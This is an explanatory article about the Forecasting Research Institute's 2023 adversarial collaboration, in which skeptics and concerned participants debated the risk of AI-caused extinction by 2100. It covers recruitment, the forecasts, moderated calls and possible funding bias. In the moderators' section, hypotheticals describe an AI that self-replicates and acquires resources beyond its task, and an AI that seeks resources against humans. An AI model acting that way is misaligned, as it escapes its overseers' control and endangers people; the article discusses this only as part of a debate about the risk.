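# The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk: design and participants

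## The 2022 tournament and the disagreement it left unexplained

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years. Half thought the chance was tiny and half thought it was substantial. FRI paid them to spend eight weeks arguing, forecasting and looking for shorter-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The project followed up on a much larger forecasting tournament that FRI had held the year before, and much of the project's design responds to real or apparent problems with that tournament.

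### Superforecasters and the limits of their record

FRI is a research group that the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. It develops methods for getting better forecasts from people, and many of its projects rely on superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up part of the 2022 tournament with FRI, defines these as experienced forecasters with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, an earlier Tetlock research program. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*), Karger gave examples of such questions: who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, and whether protests would break out in some country.

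That record is real, but it covers a narrow range of questions and time horizons. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues acknowledge in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's 2024 report on the sequel, that most evidence on this kind of judgment concerns geopolitical questions with horizons of zero to two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock and others have also studied forecasts over 25 years and found that experts still beat a simple extrapolation of base rates on some types of question, though they did much worse than over two years. Nobody knows how far accuracy drops over most of a century.

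Forecasts of unlikely events are also hard to evaluate. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on forecasting accuracy comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. If a very unlikely event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores almost as well as one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance. Extinction by 2100 combines a very long horizon with what may be a very low probability, so a superforecaster's record is weak evidence of their accuracy on this question.

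### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Karger and Tetlock had noticed that most published estimates of existential risk came from single individuals, who used different definitions, so they wanted many people to forecast the same carefully specified events. Hadshar counts 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general.

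Participants forecast in four stages, working alone in the first. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words by Karger's estimate.

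Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because accuracy feedback comes slowly and good near-term proxies are hard to find. For short-run questions, FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, under a scoring rule meant to pay forecasters most for giving their honest probabilities. A bonus that depends on the state of the world in 2100 motivates nobody, so FRI asked participants for their own unrewarded beliefs about the long-run risks, which became the headline figures for 2100. It then paid them for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. To reward persuasion, FRI also gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

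The two groups disagreed widely about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The groups agreed about extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, which both put at about 0.004%.

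Four months of paid persuasion did little to close the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. In the first, private round, the experts' median forecast for extinction was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The experts' median then fell to about 3%, while the superforecasters' fell slightly to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger would not put much weight even on that change, since the experts may have been reacting to the news. Dropout further complicates the comparison. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts left.

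In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the stalemate is less puzzling if people, unlike ideal reasoners, look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when embarrassing feedback is less likely. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The first finding seems to me weak evidence of such bias, since anyone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive late would forecast in the same pattern. The overestimate is harder to explain away, though people who talk mostly to like-minded colleagues could make that mistake without any motive to protect their beliefs.

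### How the near-term AI forecasts turned out

In 2023 nobody could choose between the groups by checking which had forecast AI better so far. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reported the scores. Four of the resolved questions were about AI performance. Three covered standard tests of language models, and the fourth covered the year in which an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

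| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Despite their general forecasting skill, the superforecasters made a large error, and a larger one than the other group. This matters for the 2023 project because nine of its eleven skeptics came from the same pool of superforecasters.

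These four results are not enough to show that the experts deserve more trust about 2100. Fast progress in language models lies behind most of the results, so they are closer to one observation than to four. On some other questions, expecting rapid change made the experts less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumes no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, which makes it hard to settle the dispute by comparing short-run accuracy.

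The original forecasts had shown signs of this. FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-run predictions were similar. Even on when advanced AI would arrive, which FRI defined by a list of demanding capabilities, the experts and superforecasters did not differ greatly. Their medians were 2046 and 2060. They disagreed more about what would follow. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave under 3%.

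### What the critics said, and how the sequel answered them

Several people who read about the tournament or took part in it thought the failure to converge was due more to the tournament than to the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues single out three of them.

The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and doubted that they could absorb it in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other questions. The 2023 collaboration therefore covered only AI. FRI gave the skeptics a reading list and sessions with outside specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median member of the concerned group.

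Peter McCluskey, a participant, complained that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI responded by filling the concerned side with people whom staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved. This addressed a slightly different complaint. Rosenberg and colleagues restate the objection as a lack of experts who could make a compelling case for AI risk, and a person can make that case very well without knowing much about how to train a neural network. McCluskey, who was on the worried side, also admitted that he had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain to intelligent doubters why they should.

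Damien Laird complained that participants posted fewer comments and messages as the months went by. Others described the same problem beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement. One had waited more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and had forgotten the question by the time it came. Another kept wanting to set up calls because they had never known a comment thread to change anyone's mind on something this complicated. In the follow-up project, FRI kept the group small, paid participants by the hour, and added moderators and regular one-to-one video calls.

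Laird published her criticism in March 2023, a month before the adversarial collaboration began. McCluskey and Alexander published theirs in July, after its main activities had ended, so their posts cannot have shaped its design, although FRI may well have heard similar worries earlier or had them itself. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand.

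### Adversarial collaboration

For its follow-up, FRI borrowed a procedure from psychology called adversarial collaboration. Psychologists usually credit the term to Daniel Kahneman, who disliked the way researchers traded hostile papers and replies. In his version, two researchers who disagree design an experiment together, state beforehand what each expects, and let a neutral colleague arbitrate. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig used this procedure in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in a dispute over why people sometimes judge a combination of two things likelier than one of them alone. They still disagreed about how to interpret the results.

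A later attempt went better. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that everyday happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. With Mellers again mediating, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed Killingsworth's data and published their joint findings in 2023. Happiness leveled off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. For most others, it kept rising with income.

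Tetlock has promoted adversarial collaboration through a project at the University of Pennsylvania. Rosenberg and colleagues use a definition close to Kahneman's. Each side must first show that it can describe the other's view fairly. Then both agree in advance on what kinds of data would move each of them toward the other's view.

The second step is hard to apply to AI risk because no one can yet test forecasts about 2100, whereas Kahneman and Killingsworth had a dataset that could show one of them wrong that same year. FRI instead asked participants to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and state how the answers would change their forecasts. In 2023 it could therefore collect only participants' predictions of how they would change their minds, and they may not update in 2030 as they said they would.

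### Four explanations

FRI began the 2023 collaboration with four possible reasons why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. All four could be partly true at once.

One possible explanation is that the two camps had not spent enough time on each other's arguments, or had not understood them. If so, more and better discussion should bring the forecasts together. Convergence would have been strong evidence for this explanation, but continued disagreement is weaker evidence against it, because a critic can still ask for more hours or better debaters. Karger conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that one can always make this criticism of a study like his, but asked whether anyone had evidence that 1,000 hours would have worked.

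The camps might also expect different things in the next few years, for instance about dangerous capabilities or regulation. Suppose they disagree about how soon AI will write code to improve itself but agree that this would put humanity in serious danger. Their forecasts should then be closer when each person assumes that it has happened, which FRI could check by asking for conditional forecasts. Karger most hoped to confirm this explanation, because events could then settle much of the argument by 2030. The tournament had already given some reason to doubt it, because the most and least worried participants had made similar short-run predictions.

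The disagreement might instead be about how AI will develop over many decades and how well societies will respond. In that case, people could agree about everything they observed through 2030 and still disagree as much as before.

Or the difference might have little to do with AI. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, which could reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. Karger gives the example of the Cold War, where people looking at the same history disagree about whether the world ever came close to nuclear catastrophe. Such disagreements might also depend on how much people trust a long theoretical argument unsupported by precedent. FRI had no test for a difference in worldview as direct as its conditional forecasts, so the evidence for one had to come largely from what participants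 said about their reasoning and from how much disagreement remained after accounting for the other explanations.

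## How the 22 participants were chosen

To find out why people disagree about AI risk, FRI needed participants who disagreed strongly, could explain their views, and would keep talking to the other side for two months. Rosenberg and colleagues kept the study small so that participants could spend more time on it and engage more deeply than those in the tournament had. This is a reasonable way to look for the causes of a disagreement, but it reveals little about how common each view is. It also left the two groups different in many ways besides their views on AI.

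### Two recruitment routes

The skeptics came from the 2022 tournament. FRI looked for participants who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, had been collaborative, and had impressed either FRI's researchers or other participants with their written reasoning. Of the eleven it recruited, nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The tournament's experts included AI researchers, but also graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general, so neither of the two had necessarily worked on AI.

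At least half of the superforecasters met the 1% cutoff, since their median forecast at the end of the tournament was 0.38%. FRI's judgments about reasoning and temperament probably excluded more candidates than the cutoff did.

FRI recruited most of the concerned participants from outside the tournament, because critics had doubted that the tournament's experts were the best advocates of the worried view. It first asked staff at Open Philanthropy for recommendations, then searched more widely for reputable AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues give the think tank Rethink Priorities and Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, as examples of where the generalists worked. FRI's summary of the project adds that some referrals came from the broader effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most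 good, and many of whom consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

FRI wanted people who it expected would put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%, and who could explain that view clearly and discuss it without fighting. Several of the eleven people in this group also had strong public track records on short-run forecasting questions, so there were skilled forecasters on both sides.

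When FRI invited the skeptics, it already had months of their forecasts and written arguments from the tournament. For the concerned participants, it relied on reputation and on recommendations from people who knew them.

### The thresholds and the opening forecasts

The two groups' thresholds applied to different kinds of forecast. The skeptics' threshold applied to a forecast of extinction that they had already made. The concerned participants' threshold applied to FRI's guess at their forecast of existential catastrophe, which includes a lasting collapse as well as extinction, so a consistent forecaster must give it at least as high a probability as extinction alone. There was also a wide gap between the thresholds. The median AI expert in the tournament, who put extinction at 3%, would have been too worried for the skeptical group and, unless including a lasting collapse raised that figure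 a lot, not worried enough for the concerned group.

All 22 participants forecast the broader event at the start of the project, so FRI's expectations can be checked against their forecasts.

| | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment threshold | Extinction below 1%, on record from 2022 | Existential catastrophe above 10%, as FRI expected |
| Opening median | 0.1% | 25% |
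| Opening mean | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Lowest opening forecast | 0.0000001% (as printed) | 4% |
| Highest opening forecast | 3% | 65% |
| Forecasts on the wrong side of the threshold | Two (3% and 1.5%) | Three (10%, 9% and 4%) |

Five of the 22 participants therefore started with forecasts outside the range that FRI had used to define their group, but all five stayed in that group. The forecasts of the most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant were one percentage point apart, closer to each other than to those of many people in their own groups.

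The reasons for the mismatches can only be inferred. The change in the event being forecast could explain some of the difference among the skeptics, since a person can consistently give 0.8% to extinction and 1.5% to extinction or permanent collapse. But one skeptic later admitted paying too little attention at first to the collapse half of the definition, so the broader wording may not have affected every opening forecast. Six months had also passed since the tournament, during which OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The skeptics' preparatory reading may also have changed some of their views before they forecast.

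A simpler explanation for the concerned group is that recommenders were vouching for people who could explain the worried view well, which someone can do while believing that the chance of disaster is 4%.

The smallest number in the table is probably wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues print it as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion, but the participant's own note says that the entry was one in ten million and should have been one in a million. With that correction, the lowest opening forecast is another skeptic's one in a hundred million. The skeptics' median doesn't change, and neither does their mean by much, about half of which comes from a single forecast of 3%. The highest skeptic forecast is still three million times the lowest, while the concerned participants' forecasts differed by a factor of about 16. The skeptics' wide spread matters less in percentage points, where nearly all of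 them agreed and the concerned participants were more divided.

### Aliases, and the trouble with "skeptic"

Rosenberg and colleagues gave every participant an alias, assigned in random order within each group. Skeptics have aliases beginning with A to K, such as Ash, Blake and Claire, and concerned participants have aliases beginning with P to Z, such as Pascal, Riley and Stella. The researchers also put every quotation into American English so that spelling would not reveal anyone's identity.

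The list of individual forecasts identifies participants by number instead of alias, so readers cannot tell whether the initial forecast from Gus, a skeptic who distrusted risk estimates based on thought experiments, was 3% or one in a hundred million. As a result, they cannot see whether the most extreme skeptics reasoned differently from the moderate ones.

Many of the skeptics thought the name didn't suit them. They said they were concerned about advanced AI, including the risk of extinction, but thought the worst outcomes less likely than the other group did. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," Gus wrote. Blake put the other group's name, "risk-concerned," in scare quotes because Blake was concerned too. Another skeptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die and a 25% chance, since both were far too high. FRI's skeptics mostly took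 the danger seriously but gave it a low probability, so they may have argued quite differently from the skeptics in public debates about AI, who often think the whole subject is hype.

### What the selection does to the results

FRI picked participants for their opposed views, which partly explains the size of the gap between them. In the tournament, the AI experts' final median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. In the follow-up, the two groups' opening medians differed by a factor of 250, and Karger told 80,000 Hours that bringing the groups together had "accentuated" the disagreement. The mean of the 22 forecasts, about 14%, is also not an estimate of the risk, because it depends on FRI's decision to recruit eleven people from each side. With eight skeptics and fourteen concerned participants, the same group averages would have given about 18%.

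The medians are also fragile, since in a group of eleven the median is one person's forecast. The participants were not chosen at random, and no calculation of sampling error can correct for that. If the eleven concerned participants had been a random draw from a larger population of similar people, a standard calculation would give a range of 10% to 35%, which would contain that population's median about 93% of the time. The same calculation for the skeptics would give 0.05% to 0.5%. These ranges are far apart, so under that assumption chance alone would not explain the gap between the groups.

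Karger had already conceded a similar problem with the tournament, calling its experts a convenience sample who were younger than the usual idea of an expert and had more ties to effective altruism. He said he would rather have sampled from a well-defined list of people. The follow-up moved further from that approach by using those ties to find its concerned participants. This is defensible for a study of what divides the two sides, which needs people who can argue their positions well more than it needs typical ones. But the results describe these 22 people first, and apply to AI experts or forecasters in general only by analogy.

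Each group shared a profession and, to some extent, a social world. Nine of the eleven skeptics had built their reputations in forecasting tournaments, where relying on base rates and making small adjustments tend to work well. The concerned participants were researchers whom Open Philanthropy's staff knew or approved. If the groups reason differently, the cause could be something about AI risk, their training, or the people they associate with. To separate these causes, FRI would have needed enough worried superforecasters and enough unworried AI safety researchers to compare views within each profession. The skeptics included only two domain experts, which is too few for that comparison.

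The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found its skeptics among people who had signed up for a four-month forecasting tournament and written excellent explanations in it. Any group recruited that way would probably look conscientious, whatever it believed about AI. FRI's researchers noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily, and suggested that skeptics may be more conscientious. That could be true of people who doubt AI risk in general, but FRI's recruitment could also explain the difference.

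Participants' incentives may also have differed. A commenter on the same summary argued that AI safety researchers have a large stake in the answer, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster could raise an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3% and lose little. The commenter granted that superforecasters might have biases too. One possibility is professional pride, since a forecaster who has done well by doubting dramatic predictions has a reason to keep doubting them.

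### Regression to the mean

Choosing people for their extreme answers also introduces a problem called regression to the mean. A forecast partly reflects a settled view and partly chance, such as the forecaster's mood that day or an extra zero typed by mistake. People whose first answers were extreme will therefore tend to give less extreme ones the next time, even if nobody has changed their minds. If the two sets of answers are equally spread out and have a correlation of *r*, someone whose first answer was a distance *d* from the average can be expected to be about *r* × *d* from it the second time. With probabilities this small, it makes sense to measure distance in factors of ten. If the correlation were 0.8, for example, a forecaster whose first answer was ten times lower than the typical superforecaster's would be expected to give one about six times lower the second time.

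Most of the regression toward the mean should have happened before the debate started, because FRI chose the skeptics by their 2022 forecasts but measured changes of mind from new forecasts they gave in April 2023. Two skeptics started above 1%, as regression would predict, but the broader question and the news about AI would also have raised their forecasts. The concerned participants were chosen mainly by reputation, so their selection was less likely to depend on a fluke in a single forecast.

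It also helps that FRI kept the five people whose opening forecasts did not fit. If it had replaced them with people whose opening forecasts were more extreme, the two groups would probably have moved closer together over the eight weeks even without persuasion. Individual forecasts could still move this way. Someone who starts at 65% is more likely to come down a little than to go up, and not necessarily because of anything a skeptic said.

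### How the groups compare with AI experts at large

Karger cited the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which starts from a defined pool of published computer scientists, as an example of better sampling. Katja Grace has led four rounds of the survey since 2016. The 2023 round, the closest in time to FRI's project, asked 1,321 researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates the result as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

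The concerned participants' median was five times the survey's median of 5%, and the skeptics' was a fiftieth of it, though one concerned participant gave 4%. Unlike FRI's question, the survey's also covered humanity losing power without dying out or collapsing, and it had no 2100 deadline. Both differences should raise the survey's figure, so the same researchers would probably have given less than 5% on FRI's question.

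The 2026 paper also shows how much a self-selected group's estimates can differ from the researchers'. Its subjects had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard on AI risk, and before it began they gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on nearly the same question. Some of that difference may come from changes in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

The typical researcher may not be the right standard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. A concerned participant could reply that the 5% comes largely from people who have not studied the problem. A skeptic could answer that most people who choose to study it were already worried. Both may be right, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two effects.

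FRI has since built a broader panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the panel's ninth wave, FRI asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). This panel is better suited to showing what experts in general believe than 22 people chosen for their opposed views. However, its answers to this question are not directly comparable with the opening forecasts of 2023, because a catastrophe on that scale could leave billions of survivors.

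## Eight weeks of discussion and the people who ran it

The main work ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The 22 participants posted their forecasts and argued in writing on a private website. They also argued in video calls, each between one skeptic and one concerned participant.

### The skeptics' extra preparation

FRI asked the skeptics to start with the "Most Important Century" essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argues that AI could speed up science and economic growth so much that this century shapes the whole human future. Open Philanthropy staff recommended further reading on existential risk from AI. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from the AI company DeepMind, the British government research agency ARIA, and Open Philanthropy.

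Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe any equivalent for the concerned group, such as a reading list on failed predictions of technological upheaval or a session with an AI researcher who thinks the danger is small. The reading and expert sessions addressed Alexander's complaint about the tournament's doubters, but not other readers' opposite complaint that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The difference might be justified if AI safety researchers already knew the standard objections, but McCluskey admitted that he was unprepared for intelligent doubters, which suggests that some do not.

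### The forum and the calls

Most of the discussion took place on the forum. FRI moderators looked for the main points of disagreement and opened a thread on each. The pace was uneven. Eve, a skeptic, posted a long challenge on April 5 and waited 16 days for the first reply from Wesley, a concerned participant. The two then exchanged seven posts in four days. Long waits like Eve's had frustrated people in the tournament, and the calls let participants avoid them.

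Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one call with someone from the other group. FRI asked both people to start by summarizing each other's views, which let them correct any misunderstandings. The pair then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change one or both of their forecasts for 2100. In most calls a moderator steered the conversation and asked follow-up questions. FRI recorded the calls, and its team moderated about 35 of them, each an hour long.

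Eleven pairs meeting four times each would make 44 calls, so the moderators attended most of them. Even with a new partner each time, a participant would have spoken privately with only four of the eleven people on the other side. Everything else they learned about that side's thinking came from written posts.

### Blake and Wesley

Rosenberg and colleagues include a transcript of one moderated call, between Wesley and Blake, a skeptic who put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. Wesley offered the analogy of a car speeding down a highway with no working brakes, a stuck accelerator and an engine that keeps getting more powerful. One observer cannot say exactly how the driver will die but expects a crash unless someone fixes the engine. Another points out that the driver has been fine so far and expects that to continue. Wesley thought that he and Blake really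 disagreed about whether the situation was stable, and that the details of the car mattered much less.

Blake found the analogy useful up to a point and would not have been surprised by a crash. But Blake said that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting that the car would crash between mile marker 1 and mile marker 1.1, and found it suspicious that the danger would fall within the lifetimes of people now living.

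The moderator asked whether Blake doubted that AI capable of causing extinction would arrive this century or that it could kill everyone so quickly. Blake would not rule out either explanation. Wesley tried to separate the two explanations by imagining that a far more intelligent alien species lands on Earth, finds oxygen poisonous and wants a different atmosphere. If Blake expected humans to survive, they disagreed about how hard people are to kill, and if Blake would be terrified, they disagreed about whether AI would ever resemble the aliens. Blake agreed with this analysis but did not choose an answer.

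With five minutes left, the moderator asked for promising cruxes. They discussed whether existing safeguards would be enough for powerful AI or whether someone would invent better ones in time. The existing ones looked inadequate to Blake, who did not know whether better ones would come in time and granted that this might seem inconsistent with a forecast of one in a thousand. Wesley could not see how those answers led to such a low number.

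The moderator then suggested, as an explanation, that Blake might be giving most of the probability to outcomes nobody had thought of, while Wesley was concentrating on outcomes they could describe. Blake said this might be fair. Wesley thought it was close, but asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley argued that if the future is unpredictable, there is no reason to expect nearly all surprises to leave humanity alive.

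The call helped to identify the disagreement, which was about what someone should expect by default when the details are too complicated to predict. But it did not produce a forecasting question that would settle it, and Wesley said that forecasts could not resolve most of their disagreements. Blake compared the search for a decisive crux to pinning jello to a wall. The moderator twice had to cut off the conversation just as it was becoming productive, so a longer call might have achieved more, though perhaps without producing a question that anyone could answer by 2030.

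### What the moderators did

Rosenberg and colleagues credit Taylor Smith and Bridget Williams as moderators, but do not name the moderator in any printed exchange. The moderators were expected to step in when discussion became combative, and did so in a few cases. Some participants calmed down by themselves. Eve accused Wesley of reacting to a familiar pattern without engaging with the argument, and Wesley suggested that Eve had dismissed a paper after searching it for one word. Eve then took responsibility for the heated tone, and Wesley proposed that they try to agree on a more precise question.

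Moderators also took part in the arguments. When Blake asked why an immortal AI would be in any hurry to kill people, one moderator replied that the universe is expanding, so an AI that wants as many resources as possible loses some every year it waits, and that humans might also build a rival. The moderator admitted to being unsure of all this and said they were defending it to test it. A second moderator proposed a possible crux in which someone asks an AI to make a dinner reservation and it starts copying itself and acquiring resources. Blake called this "somewhat useful," partly because a limited incident might make people more careful and so reduce the risk.

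In a call with Zoe, a concerned participant, a moderator took the skeptical side and suggested governments would clamp down on AI after early warnings, as regulators had slowed self-driving cars. Rosenberg and colleagues list the effectiveness of government regulation among the skeptics' main arguments, but their only quotation for it comes from this moderator. Arguing for an absent side can be a good way to draw someone out, but it also means that some of the arguments in FRI's account of the debate came partly from FRI.

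### Authors and publication

The 2024 report has seven authors: Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Avital Morris, Molly Hickman, Rose Hadshar, Zachary Jacobs and Philip Tetlock. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists Tetlock as chief scientist, and Rosenberg calls himself the institute's chief executive in a comment on the forum post *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*. They and their colleagues designed the project, chose which suggested cruxes to turn into forecasting questions, and analyzed the answers.

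Participants had some influence over this work. One suggested what became a survey about AI's long-term effects, and FRI showed participants its results and took suggestions on how it had described their disagreements. But they did not write the report and could only ask for changes. In Kahneman's kind of adversarial collaboration, the opponents usually publish together, so each can refuse to sign a conclusion that seems unfair. Anonymity made joint authorship impractical here, though it may also have made people more candid.

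FRI released the report in March 2024, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. It also published anonymized data and its analysis code, so other researchers can check its calculations. A worked example in that material lists Eve's forecast of AI doom as 3%, which matches the highest opening forecast among the skeptics. If the aliases are the same as in the report, Eve, who argued fiercely with Wesley, was also the most worried skeptic at the start.

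### Open Philanthropy's part

Open Philanthropy, which Coefficient Giving (2025) announced as its own former name that November, had several roles in the project:

- It funded the work.
- Its staff recommended or approved the concerned participants.
- Its staff recommended readings for the skeptics, whose main text was by its co-founder. Karnofsky also commented on the report.
- It supplied an expert for the question sessions.
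- Its researchers were to sit on the panels that would decide how some questions had turned out.

For the project's central question, FRI counted AI as the cause of a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Half of the panel would work on global health and well-being, and half on the long-term future. Even if all the long-term future researchers blamed AI, more than 60% of the global health and well-being researchers would also have to agree. This gives some protection against the people most worried about AI deciding the question alone, but the whole panel would still work for the same foundation.

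Because this panel could not meet after human extinction, its practical effect was on how participants understood "cause," which was defined broadly. Discussing the same wording in a question about the death of 60% of humanity, Blake said that by 2100 it would be hard to imagine any such disaster, other than an asteroid strike, that did not involve AI. For a question about American AI regulation, FRI planned to settle ambiguities with forecasters recommended in equal numbers by the two camps, an arrangement it could have used more widely.

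Open Philanthropy was a major funder of AI safety work, so a reader might suspect that the project favored the concerned side. Such a bias would make the result on one of FRI's questions more convincing. If skeptics remain unpersuaded after reading material chosen by worried people and questioning experts who share the worry, their doubts are less likely to come from a lack of exposure to the arguments.

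The same arrangement is less helpful for learning whether the concerned participants would have changed their minds under equal pressure. They had no comparable reading to do, and some may have worked in organizations that depended on Open Philanthropy's grants. This doesn't show that the foundation interfered with the analysis, but the comparison would have been fairer with an outside arbiter and reading lists that each side chose for the other.

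### Hours and pay

FRI asked participants to spend 3 to 10 hours a week on the project, or 24 to 80 hours over eight weeks, and paid them by the hour for up to 10 hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the paid maximum, while the median concerned participant worked 31, or about four a week. Totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours, so some people worked unpaid hours.

The three expert sessions account for only three hours of the 49-hour gap between the two groups' medians. The skeptics also had more to read, but Rosenberg and colleagues say the skeptics generally chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations. The skeptics also answered more of the questions. Seven to eleven of them gave a usable forecast on each ten-minute question, compared with five to eight concerned participants.

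Many of the concerned participants worked on AI risk professionally, so their lower figure does not mean they knew less about it. For persuasion, the relevant figure is the time each person spent on the other side's arguments, but the totals also include time spent writing forecasts and defending their own position. Still, 31 hours leaves much less time for those arguments than 80. The project therefore gives better evidence about how skeptics respond to studying the case for AI risk at length than about how concerned researchers respond to studying the case against it.

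Participants were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra for changing their minds or persuading others. This avoided encouraging them to fake agreement, but it also meant there were no prizes for helpful explanations, as there had been in the tournament. The money may have mattered less to participants with demanding full-time jobs, which could explain part of the difference in hours.

### Could each side explain the other?

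After the project, FRI asked everyone to name each side's three best arguments. It then compared how each group described its own case with how the other group described it.

| | The group's own arguments | The other group's version |
|---|---|---|
| For lower risk | Extinction needs many things to go wrong; killing everyone is hard; theory needs real examples; AI may not want to harm people; people can probably control AI; 2100 is too soon | Extinction needs many things to go wrong; killing everyone is hard; the case is mostly theoretical; people may be able to stop dangerous AI |
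| For higher risk | Survival needs many things to go right; base rates are a poor guide; progress is fast; AIs with different goals may all seek power; alignment is hard; competition discourages caution | Poorly understood technology is risky; base rates are a poor guide; progress is fast; AIs with different goals may all seek power; alignment is hard; competition discourages caution |

The lists are similar, which suggests that the groups had heard each other's arguments. However, FRI's list of the concerned group's answers has no separate entry for the skeptics' doubt that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, although a few individual answers touch on it.

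The skeptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. A reader pointed out the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which announced the report. The argument is close to the point on which Blake and Wesley got stuck. A skeptic could know that alignment is hard and progress is fast but still treat each as one more step on an unlikely path to disaster. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who put the argument this way in the survey, so the skeptics may have omitted it because few people had stressed it.

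The skeptics were also much more likely to name precaution as one of the other side's best arguments. This is the argument that people should take very dangerous possibilities seriously even if they are unlikely. It is a reason to spend money on safety, but not to think that catastrophe has a 25% chance. Some skeptics may have found the concerned group's policy advice easier to accept than its forecast.

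Listing an argument takes less understanding than explaining how its supporters would answer an objection. The lists also combine the answers of up to eleven people, so a group could name all six of its opponents' arguments even if no member knew more than three. FRI itself judged how similar the lists were. In a stricter test, which the economist Bryan Caplan calls an ideological Turing test, readers would try to tell genuine statements from imitated ones. FRI also had no matching survey from before the project, so it could not show how much of this understanding came from the eight weeks of discussion.

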